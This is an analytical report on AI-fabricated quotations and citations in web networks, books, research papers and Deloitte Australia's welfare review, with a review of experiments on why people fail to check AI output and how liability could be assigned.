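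Brian Merrygold, one of the new writers, had an AI-generated portrait and biography. His review of the game *Resident Evil Requiem* ran on Videogamer, which told readers that experts spend hours testing each game. Metacritic, which combines critics' scores, deleted the review. Its co-founder Marc Doyle told Press Gazette that it cuts ties with any publication that posts an AI-generated review, pending an investigation. *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (Waugh, 2026) includes the full statement.

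A byline normally gives writers a reason to check their articles, because mistakes hurt their reputations, but an invented writer has no reputation to lose. Videogamer's Benny Carter claimed to have a master's degree in media and communications from Oxford, but the university told Aftermath that it had no record of him and did not offer the degree.

Clickout also published AI-written articles under the name of a real person, Ben Touati, who had lost his job there in March 2026. He found out in May and made a data protection claim, and the company moved the articles to another name. Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* that 28 casino articles appeared under Touati's byline on a revived German site in July.

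Many of the errors were easy to find. A report on the Clickout site She Kicks gave the score of the Women's FA Cup final as 2-0 when Manchester City had won 4-0. It also named the wrong scorers and quoted a manager who had left the club the year before. The site quickly took the report down, but *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (Waugh, 2026) found invented quotations in other articles too. Clickout did not answer questions for that article, but later told Press Gazette that it uses AI "in tandem with human checks and edits" and was improving both.

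### When Google removes a site

Google has more power over these networks than any regulator or court has shown so far. It told Aftermath and Press Gazette that its policies forbid "publishing content at scale for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings". A separate policy bars outside content that exploits a site's good ranking, such as casino advertising on a medical site. Neither rule depends on accuracy, so a network could break them even if it checked every fact, and a small site full of fabrications might comply with both.

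Brown Brothers Media faced a severe penalty. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google, and its articles often filled the top of Google News with slight variations on one story. Google made only a generic comment when Futurism first asked about the company. The exposé appeared on September 17, 2026, and *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company had stopped publishing by September 30, at least temporarily. *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (Madata.GR, 2026) reports that by early October the company's sites had vanished from Google News, and even searches for their exact names no longer found them.

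Clickout has coped better. GamesHub's search traffic reached its highest level in at least two years in August 2025, after the casino pages arrived, then halved by late September and stabilized. Google removed Videogamer from its results after the site switched to AI articles (OpenCritic's *Legacy Games Media Site VideoGamer Completely Removed From Google*). Another Clickout site, Esports Insider, disappeared from the results in March 2026, but the company appealed, and by June the site ranked first in Britain for "non-gamstop casino" and had an estimated 418,000 visits a month. Gamstop lets people with gambling problems block their own access to British gambling sites, so the phrase attracts people looking for a way around the block.

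A penalty on one site does little harm to an owner with hundreds. If Clickout bought a site for $2 million and earned $200,000 a month from it, it would recover the price in ten months, and a penalty in the second year would not turn the purchase into a loss. However, Clickout reported a loss of £3 million on turnover of £40 million in the year to September 2024.

The staff have less protection. Touati's manager gave Google's removal of Esports Insider as one reason for letting him go, even though Touati had refused to publish AI-written articles.

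Google also tends to act after journalists have found the problem, and its copyright complaint system can be used against them. Soon after Press Gazette published its Clickout investigation, Google removed the article from search because of a copyright complaint that it copied one in The Verge, which had not complained. Google had restored the article by March 31, according to *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026). The complainant has not been identified.

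### *The Future of Truth*

Matt Holt Books, an imprint of BenBella Books, published *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* by Steven Rosenbaum, an American filmmaker and author, on May 12, 2026. Five days later the New York Times asked him about quotations that seemed to be false, and the following evening he confirmed that AI tools had produced them.

The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected to the words the book attributed to them. A real quotation from the researcher Meredith Broussard came from an interview, but the book credited it to one of her own books. AI had added several words to a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre, who said the altered version still represented his views.

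Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude for research, marked in his notes which information came from AI, and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. He told Ars Technica that this had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". It is unclear from his account whether the false quotations reached the fact-checker.

Either is plausible. A checker who receives only marked claims won't see a quotation that lost its mark between the notes and the manuscript. Similarly, a paraphrase turned into a quotation in the Ars Technica reporter's outline. Kyle Orland, who interviewed Rosenbaum for Ars Technica, gave another reason, that fact-checkers, like newspaper editors, are used to taking direct quotations on trust.

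Wired published an excerpt two days after the book came out. Its editors later said they had verified every quotation in the excerpt. The magazine had not done this a year earlier for an article about online weddings that turned out to be fabricated. A publisher could afford to do the same check for a whole book. If a book contains 200 quotations and each takes ten minutes to trace, the check takes about 33 hours.

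### What book contracts leave to the author

Trade publishers rarely pay for those hours. They edit for structure and style, and a lawyer may read a manuscript that could lead to a lawsuit, but the author usually has to do the fact-checking or pay for it. In the standard contract, the author warrants (formally promises) that the work is original and defames nobody, and often that its factual statements are true or carefully researched. The author also agrees to indemnify the publisher, which means covering its costs if a breach of those promises leads to a legal claim.

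This arrangement is partly sensible because the author did the research and knows where each quotation came from. But it protects the publisher against lawsuits, and most false quotations never lead to one. Swisher could complain to a newspaper about a sentence that made her sound stiff, but she would struggle to show that it had defamed her. Readers get nothing from the warranty because they are not parties to the contract.

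Rosenbaum's contract is private, but he accepted the usual division of blame by taking "full responsibility", and said he was working with the editors to correct the affected passages. He later put more of the blame on the chatbots, and said he would keep using AI for research. He also suggested that publishers may start requiring authors to trace each quotation to its source, a check that would have caught all four errors described above.

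### A textbook with missing sources

In June 2025 Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research, checked 18 of the 46 references in *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced* by Govindakumar Madhavan, a $169 ebook from Springer Nature. Two-thirds of those 18 did not exist or contained substantial errors. If the other references were similar, an editor who looked up two at random would have had about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one with such a problem.

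Springer Nature first said it was looking into the book, then retracted it in July. The publisher requires authors to disclose AI use beyond copy-editing, and the book contained no disclosure. Madhavan did not say whether he had used AI, so the evidence that he did is the book's references. Like King Features with its freelancer, Springer Nature relied on the author to report any AI use.

Scholarly publishers also have a weaker commercial reason to check individual titles. They sell many ebooks to university libraries in large packages, so a library may acquire a book that no librarian chose, and students can read it without paying. A book with a bad reference list adds as much to the size of the package as a book with a good one.

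### Fabricated references in research papers

The most reliable count of such references in journals comes from a 2026 study in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes. They examined 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

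The average paper in that study has about 50 references, and an affected paper has one or two fabricated ones. If only one is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five references has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Most affected papers would therefore pass a spot check, unlike Springer Nature's textbook, so a journal would need to check every reference.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, shows how much work it takes to confirm that a reference is fake. Its researchers checked 464 candidate references by hand and counted only those with provably false details. They confirmed 30, in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of the data. One had a real title and the correct venue but listed entirely wrong authors, so a reader who searched only for the title would have found a genuine paper and missed the error. At the largest conference in the study,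 confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

A broader study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covers 111 million references from four collections, including preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. It estimates that about 147,000 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025, roughly 36 times the Lancet total for more than three years. The wider range of fields explains some of the gap. The study also estimates a total for whole collections, whereas Topaz and colleagues counted only the references they identified, so their total is better read as a minimum.

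The broader study also found more hallucinated references in research areas with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that AI tools caused the increase. Papers by single authors and small teams had substantially higher rates than papers by large teams. A co-author may catch a false reference, although large teams may differ in other ways too.

Expertise in AI does not prevent the problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of them were from the most recent conference.

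### Who bears the loss

| Business | Who bears most of the loss | What it cost the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Web networks | Readers, dismissed writers and the newsrooms they displaced | Search traffic, in one case only for a few months |
| Trade books | The author and the people misquoted | Time spent on corrections, and some embarrassment |
| Scholarly books | Libraries and researchers who look for the missing works | Future sales of one title |

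The trade book comes closest to making the person who made the mistake bear its consequences. Rosenbaum's name is on the cover, and his reputation suffered. The risk to his reputation still didn't lead to an adequate check, probably because he thought he already had one. Correcting a later edition does not remove the false quotations from copies of the first printing that readers have already bought.

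Scholarly authors may come to face a much heavier penalty than retraction. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented citation can meet the definition of misconduct in US federal regulations when citations serve as data, as they presumably do in a review article whose findings rest on the works it lists. A misconduct finding can end a researcher's career, but it would leave the publisher's incentives unchanged.

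Libraries could put more pressure on publishers than individual readers can, because they buy in bulk and renew contracts. But they would need to know which books were faulty, and Retraction Watch looked into the machine learning book only after a reader tipped it off.

Readers of the casino sites have no one to negotiate for them. If someone signs up to Gamstop to stop gambling and then finds a casino through Esports Insider, Clickout may receive a share of the money they lose. Esports Insider's ranking recovered on appeal, but the reader has no similar way to get the money back.

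## Deloitte Australia: a consultant's report and its refund

A client who has paid for a report can ask for a refund, whereas readers of a bad book or website rarely get anything back. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked for a refund in September 2025, after Deloitte's Australian firm sold it a review that cited nonexistent works and quoted words a judge never wrote. Freedom of information requests have since made many of their letters and emails public, so outsiders can compare what Deloitte and the department each checked.

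### The commission

The department hired Deloitte on December 23, 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that can cut off welfare payments to job seekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to examine the software's code and judge whether it followed the law and the department's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) puts the price at A$439,000, and CFO Dive found it listed at about A$440,000 on the government's procurement register. The firm delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a Final Report dated July 4.

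Deloitte (2025) described its use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance, which manages the panel of approved consultants. The employment department had approved the firm's request to analyze the code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Without clearing it with the client, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own system, MyAssist, at the end of the review to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations" from a list of sources.

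Both jobs sound clerical, which may be why nobody thought to declare them. But completing a citation means supplying missing details, such as a title, year or page number, and language models often invent them.

### What Chris Rudge noticed

Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The Final Report attributed a book to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited it six times, with different page numbers each time. Crawford confirmed that she had never written it.

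A journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent questions on August 22. That afternoon, Deloitte proposed a statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). In a letter that evening, the firm told the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list.

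Five days later the journalist had more questions. The report quoted "Justice Davis" on who must prove a welfare debt, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about the government's automated debt notices. The judge's name is Davies, the orders have no such paragraphs, and the quotation appears nowhere in them. The case number in the citation belonged to an unrelated migration matter. This error was in the body of the report, so Deloitte's assurance of August 22 was wrong.

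On September 2, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that AI tools had caused errors and that the employment department knew this. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, disputed the second claim in a September 8 letter from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), writing that "at no point" had Deloitte told the department that AI was responsible. She also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax, and it did.

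### What the corrected version disclosed

Deloitte sent corrected documents on September 26, and the department published them on October 3. The methodology section now mentioned a GPT-4o tool, which the firm said it had used for "traceability and documentation gaps", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article. But the department had approved this tool for the code, and Deloitte's letter listing the changes does not mention disclosing the tools that had caused the citation errors.

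The firm also changed its account of the review step. In September it said staff had reviewed the AI output in line with policy but missed some errors. In Deloitte's (2025) apology on October 14, chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The second account suggests that staff skipped at least part of the review, a difference that matters to a client deciding whether to trust the firm's other reports.

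More corrections followed. The current version dates from February 3, 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### Why the department accepted the report

On July 1, three days before delivery, a department official emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues". Nine were broken links in the footnotes and three were misplaced or missing page numbers. The official proposed that the department finish its comments by the end of the next day.

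Somebody at the department clicked on links but treated a dead one as a formatting problem, not as a sign that the source might not exist. Clicking links could not catch the Crawford book, the other articles that Rudge questioned or the *Amato* citation, because they had none.

After the story broke, staff checked every footnote in both documents. About 20 of the Final Report's 141 footnotes cited something they could not find, though a few of those works may exist. Checking ten footnotes at random before accepting the report would have taken perhaps two hours, with about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one of these.

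Nobody did this, probably because the department was buying the judgment of specialists. Economists call such services credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't easily judge even after receiving them. The department would have had less need for Deloitte if it had been confident that it could compare its own code with the law. The review was also supposed to be independent, which gave officials a reason not to dispute its contents.

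A client with no knowledge of welfare law can still check whether a cited book exists. References are one of the few parts of an expert's report that a client can easily test, and their accuracy gives some indication of the care that went into the rest.

### What a fixed price rewards

Consultants on a fixed price earn the same however long the work takes, so they keep the value of every hour they save. Those paid by the hour can bill for checking, as law firms can.

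It isn't clear which arrangement applied here. The Department of Finance's *Guide to Purchasing Services* (2026) says that panel contracts use hourly or daily rates agreed in advance unless the parties choose another model, such as a fixed price. Deloitte had to deliver a report of professional quality to receive its final payment, which suggests a fixed sum paid in stages.

In the delegation model, the firm usually wants more checking than the worker does. A fixed fee makes that difference smaller because a consultancy can sell the hours it saves, and the client then bears more of the risk.

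But the time saved was small compared with the fee, and Deloitte's own rules told staff to check AI output against sources and to tell clients about AI use. The fixed price explains why a firm might leave no time to check citations, but it is a weaker explanation for why this team broke those rules. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator who questioned officials about the case, argued that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

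### How large was the refund?

Deloitte refunded about 22 percent of the contract price and kept roughly A$341,000. To compare that with the cost of checking, suppose a consultant charges A$300 an hour. The two documents have 185 numbered footnotes in total. Looking each one up might take ten minutes, and reading enough of each source to confirm that it supports the sentence might take half an hour.

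| | Amount | Share of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A$439,000 | 100% |
| Refund | A$97,587 | 22% |
| Half an hour on every footnote | A$27,750 | 6% |
| Ten minutes on every footnote | A$9,250 | 2% |

On these assumptions, the refund was more than ten times the cost of the quicker check. But if Deloitte had cared only about the refund, skipping the quicker check would have saved money on average whenever the chance of having to repay was below about 9.5 percent, and skipping the slower one whenever it was below about 28 percent. In this case the errors came to light because a specialist knew his colleagues' work well enough to recognize titles they had never written.

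The bad publicity presumably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did. Even so, *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a Department of Finance briefing, lists at least four other Deloitte contracts with the Australian government that were active in late 2025, worth about A$26.8 million in total.

The size of the refund also had little to do with the harm, because Rishniw asked for the final instalment, whose amount was set by the payment schedule. If that instalment had been a tenth of the price, Deloitte would have refunded about A$44,000 for the same errors. A client has more leverage if it holds back a larger share until it has checked the references, and the Finance guide now recommends payment by milestones.

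The department's staff spent time doing the check that Deloitte should have done. In its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte accepts no duty of care to anyone except the Australian government, so the scholars it misquoted and the job seekers subject to the software could not rely on the contract.

### Can the findings survive false references?

Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not "impact, affect or change" its findings and recommendations. The department was less sure at first. Rishniw wrote in September that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. By the time the department released the corrected version, it held that the substance remained, according to RealKM. The same article includes the opposing argument that nobody can trust recommendations that rest on a flawed base.

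Which view is right depends on the finding. Deloitte's conclusions about the software came mainly from code, interviews and internal documents, and removing a citation to a nonexistent book about the rule of law doesn't change that evidence. Austaxpolicy reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman separately found that agencies had cancelled payments unlawfully under the framework. That finding gives some support to Deloitte's general concern about the system, but it doesn't confirm what the firm found in the code.

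The *Amato* passage is harder to defend. The rule in the invented quotation may be good law, but a report on whether software follows the law relied on a judge's authority for the rule when the judge had not written the quotation.

Deloitte's replacements for the false references cast doubt on its statement that staff gave the AI tools a complete list of sources to format. It replaced all six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book with citations of a single real chapter that she co-wrote, giving no page numbers. It replaced an invented article on lessons from the social security system with a real one by the same author about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office, and added a second source. If the real sources had been on the list, it is odd that Deloitte needed to supplement one of them.

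Deloitte could replace these references without changing its conclusions because the conclusions had never depended on them. In that sense, it was right that the findings stood. But such references make a report look better supported than it is, and a client can't use them to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

Deloitte said staff reviewed the approved code tool's output before using it, as they did with the citations. Their review of the citations missed about 20 untraceable references, so a careful client would also want someone to retest a sample of the code analysis. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review of both documents, but the changes it reported were to citations, the *Amato* summary, the methodology note and the wording.

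### New terms for consultants

The Department of Finance had changed its standard forms for hiring consultants by December 2025. Its template for requesting quotes, *Schedule 5* (2025), requires an agency to either consent to AI use or forbid it. If the agency consents, suppliers must name each AI system and describe its purpose, the extent of its use and who oversees it. According to a department notice, the contract then limits the supplier to approved systems and requires quality checks on their output and detailed records of their use.

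Similar model clauses existed by July 2025 (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025), so the main change was to put them in the panel's ordinary paperwork. The government also planned a clause stating that consultants remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI (Oberon Review).

The duty to keep records is probably the most useful of these terms. A log of what staff typed into ChatGPT could have let the department find the cause of the errors in a day, instead of learning it from a letter to another department. The disclosure form would also have asked about drafting and formatting, uses that Deloitte left out of its original proposal. But Deloitte's policy already required disclosure and review, and its staff did neither properly. The new terms don't require anyone at the agency to check a report's sources.

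Finance can go further and suspend a supplier from the panel. It suspended the research company McNair yellowSquares for about a year after incidents that an independent report blamed on an employee acting outside company policy. In December 2025 officials told senators that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's listing, but no suspension appears to have been made public.

Finance first learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Standard contracts require suppliers to report significant events, but Deloitte told Finance that it did not consider the errors a significant event. Finance's regular reports to the Senate on breaches of its supplier code wouldn't have listed this contract either, because they cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more.

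### Newfoundland and Labrador, KPMG and PwC

In November 2025, weeks after Gorton's apology, Deloitte faced a similar accusation in Canada. Its report for Newfoundland and Labrador on the province's shortage of nurses and doctors cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The second case makes it harder to blame one Australian team, but it doesn't show that Deloitte failed to learn from the first, because both reports came out before either scandal. Deloitte's national firms are legally separate and liable only for their own acts, so a refund by the Australian firm puts no direct pressure on the others.

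The larger cases of 2026 involved reports that consultancies published to promote their own expertise. KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report on agentic AI (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) after the detection company GPTZero examined its 45 citations. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) describes fabrications and mangled citations, and *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) covers the same findings. Looking up all 45 citations at ten minutes each would have taken less than eight hours.

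In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported that several PwC publications from 2024 to 2026 contained invented citations and footnotes. Readers usually don't pay for promotional reports like these, so they have no final instalment to ask for back.

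## Experiments on what makes people check AI output

Deloitte admitted that its staff had not followed the proper review process, but outsiders can't tell whether the price, the schedule or trust in the tools was to blame. Experiments can separate such causes by randomly varying one condition and comparing what people do. Most of these experiments give people an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong and record how often they accept its mistakes.

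### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when the AI helping them is more accurate. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job that required strong mathematics, the first 12 as practice with feedback and the other 32 without feedback. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international test of adult skills and so knew each candidate's real score. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received AI recommendations and were told how often the AI was right. All earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

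| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application than those without AI. This fits the rational account, in which checking is less worthwhile when errors are rarer.

The extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result. The number of clicks did not differ reliably either, so recruiters probably did not open more of each application.

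The 53 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the recruiters' accuracy. If they followed a 75-percent-accurate AI only 53 percent of the time and still got 75 percent right, they must have rejected about 95 percent of its mistakes. People who were right 72 percent of the time on their own probably didn't do that, so the rates of following are probably rough.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that if nobody had overruled the better AI, it would have beaten every group that used imperfect AI. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

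The first objection matters less for citations because a lawyer can look up a case and find out whether it exists, whereas a recruiter who overrules the AI about an applicant's mathematical ability is replacing one guess with another.

### Early research on accountability

In the 1990s, long before chatbots, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" for the errors people make when they rely on automated aids. People may miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow its wrong instruction even when better information contradicts it.

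*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used simulated flight tasks to test whether people make fewer of these errors when they have to answer for their work. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did make fewer. This suggests that accountability can work, at least when it covers accuracy, whereas McClatchy's performance reviews covered whether journalists used AI.

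### Pay and feedback

Recent experiments have mostly varied financial incentives. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confident wrong answers to the others.

The first study had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Participants without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. People who asked it and got a wrong answer used that answer about 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". Access to the chatbot also raised confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

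In another study, they offered half of 450 online participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the other group, and solved 46 percent of those puzzles correctly instead of 31 percent.

The study combined pay with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. The combination also raised accuracy on a puzzle people did without the chatbot, from 42 to 64 percent, which suggests they were trying harder in general, not becoming especially suspicious of AI. Even with pay and feedback, they accepted most of the wrong answers they received.

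In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Their AI system almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know", much as a lawyer can drop an unconfirmed citation.

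In an experiment with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with AI, these stakes cut requests for its advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised right answers from 10 to 17 percent. But they said "I don't know" only 2 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for people with the same stakes and no AI. In a later experiment, reminders of the stakes before every question raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2 to 8 percent for people with AI, compared with 41 percent for people without it.

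These participants got 17 percent of answers right and about 81 percent wrong, losing an average of about 6 cents per question. They would have lost nothing by declining every time, so someone who knew the AI's error rate and cared only about the payoff would not have answered as they did. But they rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, and if they had been right 74 percent of the time, answering would have earned them almost 5 cents per question.

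Misplaced trust explains the result, and effort alone does not, since saying "I don't know" takes even less effort than asking the AI. As in the delegation model, raising the stakes has a limited effect when misplaced trust is the cause.

### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues, who proposed a bonus for solving tasks without the AI, tested one on 180 people. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and saw an AI system's answer and its confidence for each. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they reached it independently. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for independent work on images where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payout was the same for all three groups.

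| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Both bonuses sharply cut open acceptance of the AI's answers, but only the targeted one improved accuracy. It raised accuracy by one percentage point overall and by about seven points on images that people usually classify better than the AI.

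Under the flat bonus, many people clicked the button for solving an image themselves and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some may have agreed with the answer, but several wrote that they did this for the bonus. The flat-bonus group also finished more images than the group without a bonus, although doing more of the work by hand would be expected to slow them down.

The targeted bonus is hard to use in an office because it requires an AI system whose confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. A language model can produce an invented citation as fluently as a real one.

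### Fact-checkers with a bonus

Puzzles and distorted images can't be checked against a source. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to the checking that newsrooms and law firms need. They paid online workers to use web searches to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Some workers also had an AI fact-checking assistant.

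Some workers were offered a bonus that would double their pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were right. The bonus slowed them down but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. On the sentences that were hardest for the AI assistant, workers without the assistant were right 67.3 percent of the time without a bonus and 68.9 percent with one. Workers who saw the assistant's search results and the evidence it selected were right 73.3 percent of the time without a bonus and 72.4 percent with one.

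The bonus may have failed because the target was too high. Someone who is right two-thirds of the time may see no realistic chance of reaching 80 percent. The bonus did help unaided workers on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, raising their accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. But it did not stop workers who could see the AI's wrong verdicts from following them.

The information the assistant displayed mattered more than the bonus. Among workers with no bonus, seeing search results and relevant quotations raised accuracy by six points compared with working unaided. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers less accurate when the verdict was wrong. The benefit of the search results and quotations faded with practice, so it may be smaller for experienced editors or paralegals.

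*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also looked at how much effort checking takes. People judged AI answers faster when software supplied supporting information than when they had to search a PDF. But those whose support came from a language model also trusted the answers more and accepted more of them. An editor can quickly check a quotation against the relevant passage, but may only feel reassured by another AI's opinion of it.

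### Deadlines

In their second study, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave half the participants 30 seconds per puzzle. With the limit, overall accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot available fell from 52 to 39 percent. People did not consult the chatbot more often under the limit (50 percent of puzzles, against 54 percent without it), and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate.

The delegation model predicts that a deadline will lead some people to delegate without checking. The experiment does not directly support this, but its 30-second deadline also made the AI less convenient, because typing a question into a chatbot takes up much of that time. At a law firm, a deadline mostly reduces the time left for checking.

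In a pooled analysis of the three studies, time pressure did harm by making people less likely to correct the chatbot's wrong answers. The share they replaced with the right answer fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6 percent, and more people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. A reporter or lawyer in the same position might notice that a quotation looks odd but have no time to find the real one.

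### Warnings and experience

Telling people that AI makes mistakes has had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text explaining how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved mathematics puzzles with suggestions that were wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not reduce that share.

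Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment that tested a more specific warning. Researchers told students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warned students checked its source summaries significantly more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others said the time limit had cut their checking short.

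People may learn more from running into errors than from reading about them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because students who check more also find more fabrications, and people tend to overstate how carefully they work. A warning also has to overcome the trust a user has built up from the tool's past successes, and few of the lawyers who filed invented cases had been caught before.

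### From the laboratory to the office

Professionals also accept wrong AI output in more realistic work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with management consultants. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

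*AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a randomized trial in which upper-level law students did better work on legal tasks with either of two AI tools than without AI. The trial did not vary the students' reasons for checking the output. None of these experiments randomly changed how a newsroom, law firm or consultancy rewarded or assigned checking, so the evidence on that comes from other settings.

Low stakes probably explain some of the carelessness of laboratory participants, since a few cents changed what people did. But Scientific American also describes a drone warfare simulation in which participants decided whether to fire missiles at people. Participants reversed most of their judgments when a robot disagreed, although its feedback was random and the researchers thought participants were taking the task seriously.

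The same behavior can also have several causes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that someone who accepts an answer quickly may be short of time, unmotivated or unaware that AI systems invent things. A manager who sees only an unchecked brief can't tell which of these was the reason either, and each cause calls for a different response.

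The improvement from pay and feedback is the hardest result to apply to real work, because participants learned within seconds whether they were right. A lawyer may not hear about a false citation until weeks later. A reporter may never hear about a false quotation if the person misquoted doesn't read the newspaper, and the reporter then has little reason to doubt the tool.

People also learn less from feedback when errors are rare. The chatbot in that experiment was wrong about half the time, so people soon saw it fail, but someone who spot-checks a newer model's citations usually finds no errors.

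## Designing responsibility for unchecked AI work

Financial incentives improved checking only modestly in the experiments. Anyone who wants more checking has to determine who pays when unchecked work fails, what triggers the payment, and who can detect the failure.

| Design | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who can detect the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability on the signer | The lawyer, reporter or author | An error that someone finds | Opponents, people misquoted, readers |
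| Liability on the supervisor | The senior professional | An error, plus poor oversight | A court or client that asks how the work was supervised |
| Liability on the firm | The firm or its insurer | An error that someone finds | Opponents, people misquoted, readers |
| Named reviewer with paid time | The firm, in advance | Every document | A manager, who sees the hours but not the checking |
| Source records | The firm, in staff time | A missing or false record | Anyone who opens the file |
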